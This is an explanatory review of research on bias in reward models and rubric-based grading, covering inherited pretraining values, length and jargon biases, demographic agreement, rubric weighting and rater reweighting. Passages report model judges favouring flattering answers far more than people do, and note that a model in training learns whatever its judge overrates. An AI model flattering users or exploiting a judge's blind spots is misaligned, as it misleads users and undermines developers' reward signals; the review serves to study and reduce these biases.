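A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a large body of text, and can keep some of that model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

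The new study used 54 versions of such questions and two lists of words. One list concerned agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and the other communion, meaning relationships with others ("family", "friendship"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The difference was medium-sized. But even for Llama-based models, the ten highest-scoring words included more communion words than agency words, on average.

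Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the word probabilities of the original Gemma and Llama models, before any reward training. They also trained their own reward models from each, using the same data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. Removing most of the difference took about 100,000 pairs, ten times as many as MultiPref contains. Even with that many pairs, reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, remained different from the other two. The gap also persisted in another team's models after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

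A likely explanation is that few raters have to choose between love and freedom. When the labels have little bearing on a question, training is unlikely to change the model's existing scores much. If so, a developer could recruit a perfectly representative pool of raters and still get a reward model whose values on many subjects came from its pretraining text.

This evidence is limited because most of it concerns one-word answers and the controlled experiments used small models (2 billion and 3 billion parameters). A reward model that prefers "Freedom" to "Love" as a one-word answer may not show the same preference when it scores a page of advice to someone choosing between a career and a family. But the differences in word probabilities tended to grow with model size, so larger models do not seem to avoid the problem.

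The pretrained model affects the result a second time because the optimization formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its score. An answer that the model rarely gave before training may therefore still be rare afterwards. In the earlier example, the skewed pool's labels raised A from 50% to 88%. If the original model had given A only 10% of the time, the same scores would have raised it to 44%.

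### The answers on offer and the features they share

The choice of answers shown to raters can bias a reward model even if the raters are unbiased. Suppose raters always choose the more accurate answer, regardless of length, and that answer happens to be the longer one in 70% of pairs. A reward model that could always recognize accuracy would gain nothing from rewarding length. But if it often can't tell which answer is more accurate, as with the number theory problem in HelpSteer2, it will predict more labels correctly by giving longer answers higher scores.

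Raters also can't express some preferences when the answers they choose between are too similar. If both answers take the same political view, a rater who would have liked a different one has no way to show it. Ali and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*), who found that the preferences of 21 language models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. Recruiting a more varied pool of raters would do little good if the models kept offering them similar answers.

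Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how strongly reward models respond to five superficial features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers, adding one feature at a time and changing as little else as possible. To add jargon, for instance, it changed a sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and four reward models scored the same pairs. All four models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

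The reward models' choices conflicted with the majority of the human judges in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. The reward models tended to favor responses with more of a given feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly favored those with less (−0.12).

The training data contained some of the same leanings. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, the label favored an answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and an answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn slight patterns in the labels into strong preferences.

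Part of this effect comes from counting wins instead of measuring score gaps. Suppose a reward model learned the 54.4% preference for jargon perfectly and nothing else distinguished the two answers. The score gap would be only 0.18, but the answer with jargon would always score higher, so a count of wins would show a 100% preference even though the scores accurately summarized the labels. Optimization could still increase the use of jargon despite the small gap. At a tilt strength of 4, a model that initially used jargon half the time would use it 67% of the time.

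The 39.4% figure also includes ordinary disagreement, since random choices would conflict with the human majority half the time. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer no more often than people did, but they conflicted with the majority in about 40% of cases because they often chose it on different questions. Flattery also differs from the agreement that Shapira and colleagues studied, since telling someone that their question is insightful doesn't require endorsing a false belief.

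Language models used directly as judges did much worse on flattery. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These models are now old, but the result shows that replacing human raters with a model can introduce a bias the raters didn't have.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced some of the biases without new raters. They added pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature, then continued training the reward models. Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of large improvements for vagueness and jargon. For lists and sycophancy, conflicts rose by about four or five percentage points, because the reward models had not overvalued these features. Correcting for a bias without checking that the reward model has it can therefore make the model worse.

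### Why a biased reward model may not mean biased raters

A reward model's bias can have several sources, so its scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the raters caused it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven public reward models with the opinions of American survey respondents in 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to a survey question, and a formula converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents.

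Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the reward model, but the seven models tended to rank demographic groups in a similar order of agreement, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. Elle had no data on the raters and does not trace this pattern to them, though it would suggest that the raters came mostly from those groups if reward models simply copied their raters.

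The method itself could produce some of the pattern. If a reward model gives both possible answers to a question the same score, the formula turns those scores into a 50–50 split. A group that splits 55–45 will then seem to match the reward model much better than a group that splits 80–20. Several reward models that score answers equally would all appear to best represent the most evenly divided groups, so the ranking of groups would be similar for each model.

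The models were less consistent about stereotypes. When a question gave too little information to answer, some tended to choose the stereotyped answer and others "unknown". Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group did not reliably bring it closer to that group. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine reward models on the choices of PRISM's participants. How often the models agreed with participants varied by religion, ethnicity and location, and the researchers suggest this may be because raters are unevenly distributed around the world. But they didn't know who had labelled the models' training data, and the differences could also have other causes. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so the groups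 asked different questions and saw different answers. A reward model will also agree less with a group whose members choose less consistently, whatever their values.

Their measure of unfairness is the difference in agreement between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. This difference tends to be larger when there are more groups or the groups are smaller. Religion had the largest gaps for most of the reward models, but it also had many categories, some small. For one reward model, the gap between religions was 10.1 percentage points but not statistically significant.

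Li and colleagues also found that two reward models based on the same pretrained model, but trained on different preference data, had quite different gaps. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data can differ when their pretrained models differ. Both the data and the pretrained model therefore seem to matter. But preference datasets can differ in their raters, prompts or answers, so Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether the raters caused the difference.

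A newer test shows why even an apparent prejudice may not come from raters. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as Black or white, or as female or male. The requests were ones where this should make no difference, such as cooking instructions. A public reward model then scored the same answer under both prompts. On average, the answer scored about 0.24 higher when the prompt described a white person rather than a Black person, and about 0.24 higher for a man than for a woman. The version with the white person scored higher in 69% of comparisons, and the version with the man in 74%.

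Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between those answers' scores. Adding 0.24 to the score of every answer to the "white" prompt would leave all the gaps unchanged, so no label indicates whether answers to one prompt should score higher than answers to the other. The difference between the prompts therefore doesn't show that the raters favored white people and men. It may come from the pretrained model or be a side effect of fitting other labels.

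For the same reason, this difference is harmless in the reinforcement learning method that Demir and colleagues used. The method compares several answers to one prompt, so a bonus that all the answers share cancels out. But the reward model also gave a smaller bonus, 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, to answers that the language model had written for the prompt in question. This bonus doesn't cancel out, because it favors some answers to a prompt over others. The reward model could have learned to favor such tailored answers from the raters, or it could have inherited this tendency from the pretrained model.

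Demir and colleagues then used the reward model to train a language model. They started from a version that treated the two prompts almost alike because its fine-tuning data contained no references to people. Standard reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but widened the differences between its answers to the two prompts. The model also began to add stereotypes and comments about the person's race or gender. Four alternative training methods that compared the model's behavior across the two prompts slowed this change, but none prevented it.

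## Does separating objective from subjective rubric items keep bias out?

If bias enters mainly where raters use their own judgment, one remedy is to give them less to judge. A developer can write a rubric, check some items automatically, and ask raters only about the rest, instead of asking them which of two answers is better. The developer can then train a reward model on the combined scores or use them directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

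### The procedure

1. Split quality into rubric items that someone can score one at a time.
2. Send each checkable item to a tool or compare it with a reference answer. Code can count words, and a historical record can confirm a date.
3. Send the remaining items to a panel of raters, and record who they are and what instructions they had.
4. Multiply each item's score by its weight, add the results, and divide by the sum of the weights.

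*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that does much of this with language models instead of the panel. The software makes a separate request for each item so that the verdict on one is less likely to affect another. A model can also reply that it cannot assess an item.

The Swiss example shows where a rubric still depends on judgment. Answer A politely gives the wrong year, and answer B gives the right year with a joke about the Swiss. Suppose the rubric has three items: whether the year is right, whether the answer confirms the grandmother's story, and whether the tone is respectful. The tone score is the share of the panel who find the answer respectful, which is 90% for A and 45% for B. The 45% is the share of the population who enjoyed the joke in the earlier example.

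| Item | Decided by | A | B | Accuracy-first weights | Tone-first weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right year | Historical record | 0 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Confirms the story | Historical record | 1 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Respectful tone | Panel | 0.90 | 0.45 | 20% | 50% |
| Total for A | | | | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Total for B | | | | 0.89 | 0.725 |

The winner changes even though every verdict stays the same. B wins only if the weight on the year is more than 0.45 times the weight on tone, and the developer can't determine from any historical record whether it should be.

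The choice of items can have the same effect. With equal weights, B wins by 0.82 to 0.63. Suppose the developer replaces the tone item with three items, on courtesy, mockery and generalizations about a nationality, and the panel gives each answer its tone score on all three. With the five items weighted equally, A wins by 0.74 to 0.67.

The choice of panel also affects the result. In the earlier example, 65% of a skewed pool enjoyed the joke. If that pool were the panel, B's total under the tone-first weights would rise to 0.825 and B would win. An error in the panel's score changes the total in proportion to the item's weight, so this 20-point error adds 10 points to B's total under the tone-first weights but only 4 under the accuracy-first weights.

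Giving subjective items a low weight may offer little protection during training. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52% and 81% of rubric items, depending on the dataset and model, received the same verdict for every answer in a group. Such items add the same points to every total, so only the remaining items affect the ranking. Suppose a model produces B and a third answer, C, which has the right year and A's plain tone. C scores 0.98 to B's 0.89 under the accuracy-first weights, and 0.95 to 0.725 under the tone-first weights. A common reinforcement learning method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With only these two answers, C gets +1 and B gets −1 under either set of weights. Once a model reliably gets the checkable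 items right, the panel's judgments of tone can determine what it learns, even if tone has a small weight.

### What separation offers

Separate scores show which quality decided the result, so a company can look for group differences on each item, replace the panel for one item, or change a weight without collecting new labels. Scoring items separately should also keep a rater's dislike of a joke from affecting scores other than tone.

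Reference answers can also make judges much more consistent. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) used two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, to answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded all the answers. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges for only 0.2%.

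Lin removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the models grade the same answers again to find out which part mattered. Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges.

| What the judges could see | Reliability (ICC) |
|---|---|
| Official answer and scoring criteria | 0.880 |
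| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the official answer. Without it, the judges also showed a systematic bias, giving marks that were higher by about 7% of the full mark on average. The loss was greatest on questions the judges could not answer themselves, where the spread between good and bad answers fell to about a third of its original size, while a mathematics question kept all of its spread.

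These results support checking items against a reference answer where one exists. They give less support to splitting quality into many items, since the judges did just as well without the detailed criteria. They also offer little help with items that depend on judgment. Three of the 12 questions were writing tasks with no official answer, and the six sets of essays received almost the same marks as one another whether the judges had a 26-level rubric or no guidance. No person graded the essays, so Lin could not tell whether they were equally good or the judges could not tell them apart.

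The ICC has the same weakness as weighted kappa. On six other questions, which had no scoring rubric, it was only 0.466 because all the answers got similar marks. The judges' marks were no further apart on these questions than on those with detailed rubrics.

### How well do judges agree on single items?

A written criterion can still be subjective. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), one yes-or-no item was that a Kasavu saree, a traditional garment from Kerala, "must not contain heavy embellishment". Two people agreed on only 58% of the images because they had to decide for themselves what counted as heavy.

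Even mathematics can require judgment when graders give partial credit. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) reports that human graders agreed closely on whether physics students recognized the relevant concepts (ICC 0.93), but much less on the students' mathematical procedures (ICC 0.41). A tool could check the final number, but a person may have to decide how much credit a flawed derivation deserves.

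Raters can agree on a total score while disagreeing on the items that make it up. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters' total scores for economics tasks were consistent even though agreement on some individual criteria was low. This can happen when one rater is stricter than another on one item and more lenient on a different item, so the differences cancel out. A company that checks agreement only on the total would miss these differences, and they would reappear if it changed the items' weights.

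Several 2026 studies of rubric-based rewards report high agreement on individual rubric items, but they measure it in different ways. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a model judge with two of the researchers. *Rubricon* (2026) and Yazdani and colleagues each had one model judge the same items repeatedly, while Rao and Callison-Burch compared two different models.

| Study | Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
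|---|---|---|---|
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* | Model and researchers, 664 items | 89.3% | 0.76 |
| *Rubricon* | One model, eight runs | 97.2% | 0.94 |
| Yazdani and colleagues | One model, three runs, against the majority verdict | 98.7% | Not given |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Two different models | 78.5% | 0.53 |

The two highest figures show that a model gives stable verdicts, but a judge that always favors confident answers would be stable too. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed on 28% of items about critical analysis and on 14–15% of items about depth or listing things. Gemini was also more lenient, giving one set of research reports an average score of 0.77 where Claude gave 0.62. That gap is bigger than the one either judge found between the two best report-writing systems.

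Judges can differ in this way on factual items as well. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight model judges on 1,248 decisions about whether a source was relevant and supported a claim. Judges with similar overall accuracy differed substantially in how often they passed bad citations or failed good ones. Suppose half of all citations are good. A judge that passes every good citation and a fifth of the bad ones is right 90% of the time, and so is a judge that fails every bad citation and a fifth of the good ones. Training with the first judge would sometimes reward unsupported claims, and training with the second would sometimes penalize supported ones.

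The choice of judge can also affect the trained model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific rubrics with five different judges, and the resulting scores varied substantially. This is consistent with Lin's 0.2%, because Lin's judges graded finished exam answers, while a model in training can learn to produce whatever its judge overrates. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. Results improved when the team gave confident judges more weight and left out answers that caused strong disagreement, but leaving out those answers cannot correct a bias that all the judges share.

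### Agreement between models is not agreement with people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five model judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between scores from two people, from two models, and from a model and a person.

| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
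|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On linguistic acceptability, models agreed with one another as much as people did, but models and people agreed much less. If both groups had applied the same standard and differed only through random mistakes, the correlation between a model and a person would also have been about 0.36. It was 0.21, which suggests that the models shared a standard that the people did not, so adding similar judges would not close the gap.

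The gap was smaller for task quality, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as objective because it concerns constraints a judge can verify. They class hallucinations as subjective, although a person could often check whether a fact was made up. The classification may reflect how people rated the answers more than what they could have checked.

A developer who gives the subjective items to model judges may therefore replace a panel's bias with a different one. To detect the new bias, the developer would need to compare the judges' scores on each item with those of a panel that represents the intended users, because the judges could agree closely with each other and still be biased.

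### Lawyers judging the same tasks both ways

The best-known practical objection to rubrics is that they can miss what makes an answer good. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments or analyzing a contract. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompt for each level specified how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance to show.

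On each task, a lawyer either used a rubric written by legal experts to score one answer from each level or compared the same kind of answers in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
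| Individual comparisons that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the order is exactly right and 0 means no relationship, so the rubrics did little better than chance. The gap looks much larger in the first row than in the second because the rank correlation combines about 17 evaluations per task. If 17 people choose independently and each is right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each is right 54% of the time. Individual lawyers were better at recovering the intended order when they compared answers, but the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 greatly exaggerates how much better.

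The rubrics often failed to distinguish the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on one rubric item, about three-quarters of comparisons were ties. An answer with a subtler argument may meet the same rubric items as a plainer one. Other rubrics might have distinguished the answers better, and the supplied ones were not designed to measure the six qualities in the prompt.

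The main limitation is that the intended order came from prompts rather than an independent measure of quality. An experienced lawyer reviewed the approach, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons. But that check used pairwise comparison, the method that later did better. The prompts also raised all six qualities together, whereas a real answer may be deep but imprecise.

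Length is a more serious problem. The answer with the higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answers but regenerated the weaker ones to be longer. When twelve lawyers repeated 300 comparisons, they preferred the excellent answer in 43.7% of them, down from 70.3%.

If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent answers would have won 57.0% of equal-length comparisons, the midpoint of those two figures. Length would then account for about two-thirds of their original advantage over chance. The 57.0% is only a little above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the follow-up left out comparisons between good and intermediate answers and did not repeat the rubric scoring. The longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis, so some of the effect may not be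 bias.

If lawyers chose longer answers because they looked more thorough, their choices would train a reward model to favor length. The rubrics' failure to recover the intended quality order could then be partly an advantage. The experiment can't settle this because it tested how well each method recovered that order, not whether either method favored a social group or an irrelevant feature.

It also didn't test the full remedy, because the lawyers scored every rubric item themselves, with no separate check of the factual ones. And the two methods differed both in what the lawyers judged (separate items or whole answers) and in how they judged it (by giving points or by comparing).

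Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, changed only the form of the judgment. Fifteen experts evaluated 150 Chinese paintings on the same five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, both by giving scores and by comparing pairs. Their rankings agreed more when they compared pairs (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they gave scores (0.697). The difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception. Some of the rubrics' disadvantage in *JudgmentBench* may therefore come from scoring answers one at a time. A developer could keep separate items but have the panel compare answers on each one, for instance by asking which answer about the Swiss vote is more respectful.

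### People may weight the items differently

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests that one fixed set of weights does not suit everyone. Seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and gave an overall preference. The researchers estimated how strongly each quality predicted each reader's overall choice. Two readers relied relatively heavily on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave broadly high weight to several qualities.

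A developer who averaged these weights could get a rule that none of the seven would accept. But the researchers acknowledge that the result is exploratory. Sixty choices are few for estimating five weights, and readers may have picked a favorite story first and then adjusted their other answers to fit.

Splitting the judgment into five qualities left most of the disagreement in place, so different weights also can't explain all of it. Alpha was 0.04 for overall preference and between 0.02 and 0.19 for the separate qualities. If the readers had agreed on each quality and only weighted the qualities differently, alpha would have been high for each one.

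A model judge's choices hid this disagreement. It favored the story from the model trained for reasoning in 59 of the 60 pairs, while readers gave such stories 55% of their votes. A developer using this judge would get a consistent training signal for a preference that readers barely had.

### Are the objective items clean?

Separating the items protects a factual item from bias only if the rater actually checks the fact. In the 2023 experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer in the cautious answers.

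Agreement was also lowest for factual errors, the criterion that sounds most objective. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. A refusal is easy to see, but checking a fact takes work. Factual errors also influenced other raters' overall scores much less than refusals did, so a separate factual item could draw attention to errors that overall scores largely don't reflect.

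Asking raters separate questions did not make their judgments fully independent. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request, probably because they had formed a poor impression of the whole answer. The same could happen with the joke about the Swiss if one person scores both the date and the tone. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the fact-checker only the claim "Swiss women gained the national vote in 1971" and the historical record.

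Even correct factual labels may not produce a politically neutral reward model. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using three sizes of the Pythia model and four datasets on subjects such as science and common knowledge. They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average for 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size.

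The datasets contained very little political material, and Fulay and colleagues removed what they found before training. They also tested whether true statements and left-leaning statements shared wording. A basic model that used only three-word sequences showed the same lean on one dataset, but not consistently on the other three, and the cause of the lean remains unknown.

The result weakens the assumption that objective labels guarantee neutral scores, but it doesn't show that learning about truth caused the lean. The lean may have come from pretraining, like the leaning towards agency or communion in the models that Christian and colleagues studied. Training other copies of Pythia on the same statements with shuffled true and false labels would help test this. Some higher scores may also be justified, because on topics such as climate change one political statement may be closer to the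 scientific evidence than the other.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) explains political lean in general differently, arguing that the usual goals of being helpful, honest and harmless already contain assumptions associated with left-leaning politics. If so, the lean could enter when a developer chooses the rubric items, before any rater sees an answer. The argument is based on principles rather than an experiment, and it doesn't easily explain why Fulay and colleagues' reward models favored right-leaning statements about taxes.

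### The comparison with and without separation

None of these studies compared bias in reward models that differed only in whether objective and subjective items were separated. Fulay and colleagues came closest by also testing three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, which leaned left too. But those models differed from Pythia in their pretraining as well as their labels, so the results can't show whether using only factual labels made the lean smaller or larger.

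The existing results suggest that separation would help most when raters share a mistaken belief or prefer agreement to correction. For example, the question of whether muscle can turn into fat has a reference answer, so a separate factual item could reward a response that corrects the misconception even if most raters preferred one that agreed with it. Separation should help much less with tone, because the same people would still be making the same judgments. If a skewed panel prefers formal answers, a separate item for formality would reveal that preference but not correct it.

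A direct test would train three reward models from the same pretrained model, using the same answers and raters. The first would learn from overall preferences, the second from the raters' scores on every rubric item, and the third from rubric scores in which reference answers determined the scores for the factual items. The researchers would then repeat the training with a deliberately skewed pool of raters and measure how far each reward model's scores moved. Comparing the first two models would show whether splitting the judgment reduces bias by itself, and comparing the second and third would show how much the reference answers add.

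## Does modelling who the rater is reduce bias?

A developer who knows who the raters are can try to correct a skewed panel, which separating rubric items doesn't do. Rater-identity modelling covers three procedures that require different data and are used to answer different questions.

| Use of identity | What goes in | What comes out | What the developer has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Labels, each rater's group, and a target share for each group | One reward model for everyone | The groups and their shares |
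| Predicting a group's judgments | An answer and a description of the group | The label that members of the group would probably give | Which groups to consult |
| Predicting an individual's judgments | An answer, plus the person's identifier or some of their past labels | The label that this person would probably give | Whose predictions to use, and for what |

### Reweighting

In the earlier example, 80% of the raters preferred answer A with probability 0.7 and 20% preferred it with probability 0.3. The two groups were equally large in the population, so the pooled preference of 0.62 was 0.12 too high. Reweighting multiplies each label by

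weight = group's target share / group's actual share

The weights are 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for the majority's labels and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for the minority's. The weighted preference is then 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.50, as it should be. A reward model trained with these weights gives A and B the same score, and optimization at a strength of 4 leaves A at 50% instead of raising it to 88%.

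The price is precision, because half of the result now depends on a fifth of the labels. The effective size of the weighted sample, as a share of its real size, is

1 / (sum over groups of target share² / actual share)

In the example this is 1 / (0.25/0.8 + 0.25/0.2) = 0.64, so 1,000 weighted labels are about as informative as 640 from a representative pool. If the minority had supplied only 2% of the labels, the result would be 0.08. If it had supplied none, weighting could not correct for its absence.

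Removing an error of 12 points is nearly always worth the extra random error that weighting adds, but the case is less clear for smaller errors. When the groups differed by nine points, the same skewed pool caused an error of only 2.7 points. With fewer than about 190 labels on a given kind of answer, the added random error would outweigh the bias removed. Preference datasets are much larger than that, but a developer who divides raters by age, gender, ethnicity and politics at once will soon have groups with very few labels.

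Reweighting also assumes that the developer has chosen the right groups. Weighting by age and gender won't fix a skew in raters' moral attitudes, which seemed to matter more in Maurer and colleagues' analysis of offensive comments.

The second assumption is that the target is justified. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical problem here. A developer could aim for the average preference, a subgroup's preference, each person's own preference, or a compromise that is robust to disagreement, but can't tell from the labels which is right.

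Finally, the minority raters have to be representative of their group. Suppose the minority members who take up online rating work prefer A 50% of the time, while the minority as a whole prefers it 30% of the time. The weighted preference would be 0.60 instead of 0.50, and the error would not be detectable from the labels.

Some methods use identity in a way that can make the skew worse. Liu and colleagues describe a common model that gives each rater a reliability number, β, and multiplies the score gap by it:

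P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

A rater with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a high β nearly always chooses the answer with the higher score. A model of this kind can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with unusual taste. Suppose a developer fits one β for each group in the 80/20 example and doesn't allow negative values. The best fit gives the minority a β of 0 and takes the scores entirely from the majority, which puts the preference for A at 70%, further from the truth than the original 62%. In real data the effect would be weaker, since the two groups would agree on some pairs, which would raise the minority's β above 0.

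### Choosing a jury

Reweighting can use only the labels that raters gave. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that predicts the missing labels and then lets the developer choose which raters' predicted labels count.

"Jury Learning" uses 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Its model predicts how a particular rater would score a comment, using the comment, the rater's identifier and attributes such as gender, race and politics. The developer specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men. For each new comment, the software draws raters who match that description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, or use different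 juries for different topics.

A jury with the same make-up as the population has the same effect as reweighting. In the 80/20 example, a jury with six seats for each group would give an average of 0.50 if the model's predictions were right. If the model had been trained on too few labels from the minority group and predicted 0.40 for that group instead of 0.30, the average would be 0.55.

Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on new comments. The average error was 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes the same prediction for every rater, 0.81 for a model given only the raters' attributes, and 0.61 for a model given both their attributes and their identifiers. The standard classifier's error was higher for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83). With the model given both, these errors fell to 0.65 and 0.62.

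The team then asked 18 online community moderators to design juries, and analyzed 16 of them. The moderators' juries changed the standard classifier's verdict on 13.6% of comments. Part of this difference comes from the model, which also changed in the comparison. Even when the dataset's own raters served as the jury, the two models had errors of 0.27 and 0.41. Running the new model with a jury that matched the original pool would have isolated the effect of the moderators' choices.

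Whether those choices reduced bias is also debatable. The original pool was 74% White. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as large in the moderators' juries, which implies that non-White jurors held about three-quarters of the seats. Such a jury is badly skewed as a sample of the American population, but ten of the moderators said they wanted to give more say to the groups that the comments attacked, and the original pool did poorly by that standard. Gordon and colleagues make the choice visible without claiming to settle it, and they warn that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model.

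### What models learn from attributes

Gordon and colleagues tested their model on raters who were already in its training data. Predicting the labels of a new rater from a few known attributes is harder, and more useful for group-based correction. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested both cases with 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters in the United States.

| Task | Texts | Raters | Labels per rater |
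|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 48 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 50 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 49 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-350) | 350 | 104 | About 350 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 41 |

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with the kind of final layer used in reward models, to predict the label a particular person gave a particular text. One version received only the text. The others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary identifier such as "72", or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times with different random seeds to detect small differences.

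When the training data included the raters but not the texts, attributes improved the predictions on all five tasks. Identifiers improved them much more, and adding attributes to the identifiers brought no further gain. When the raters were new, neither helped noticeably. An identifier can't help with a new rater, but attributes should have helped if the model had learned how people of a certain age or education tend to judge.

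Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using attributes to recognize individuals. If only one rater in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, her description works as well as her name. To check, they compared raters whose combination of attributes was unique with raters who shared a common combination. The large gains were for the unique raters, and there was no consistent gain for the others. (This also matters for privacy. Four ordinary attributes were enough to single out some of the raters, so deleting names and identifiers from a dataset does not make everyone in it anonymous.)

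The result is discouraging for a developer who wants a group's view. A model that seems to predict how older Black women would judge an answer may only be reproducing the rating patterns of the two or three older Black women in its training data. Elle had already found that telling a reward model to answer as a member of a group did not reliably bring its judgements closer to that group's. Training on labels from members of the group may not be enough either, at least with a few hundred raters per task.

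The result is less damaging to reweighting, which uses the group's real labels and doesn't need a model to learn any link between attributes and judgments. It also doesn't show that groups judge alike. Orlikowski and colleagues scored the model on whether it predicted each person's label correctly, and a real gap between groups can leave those predictions unchanged. In the earlier example, 30% of women and 26% of men called an answer toxic, so the best guess for anyone in either group is "not toxic".

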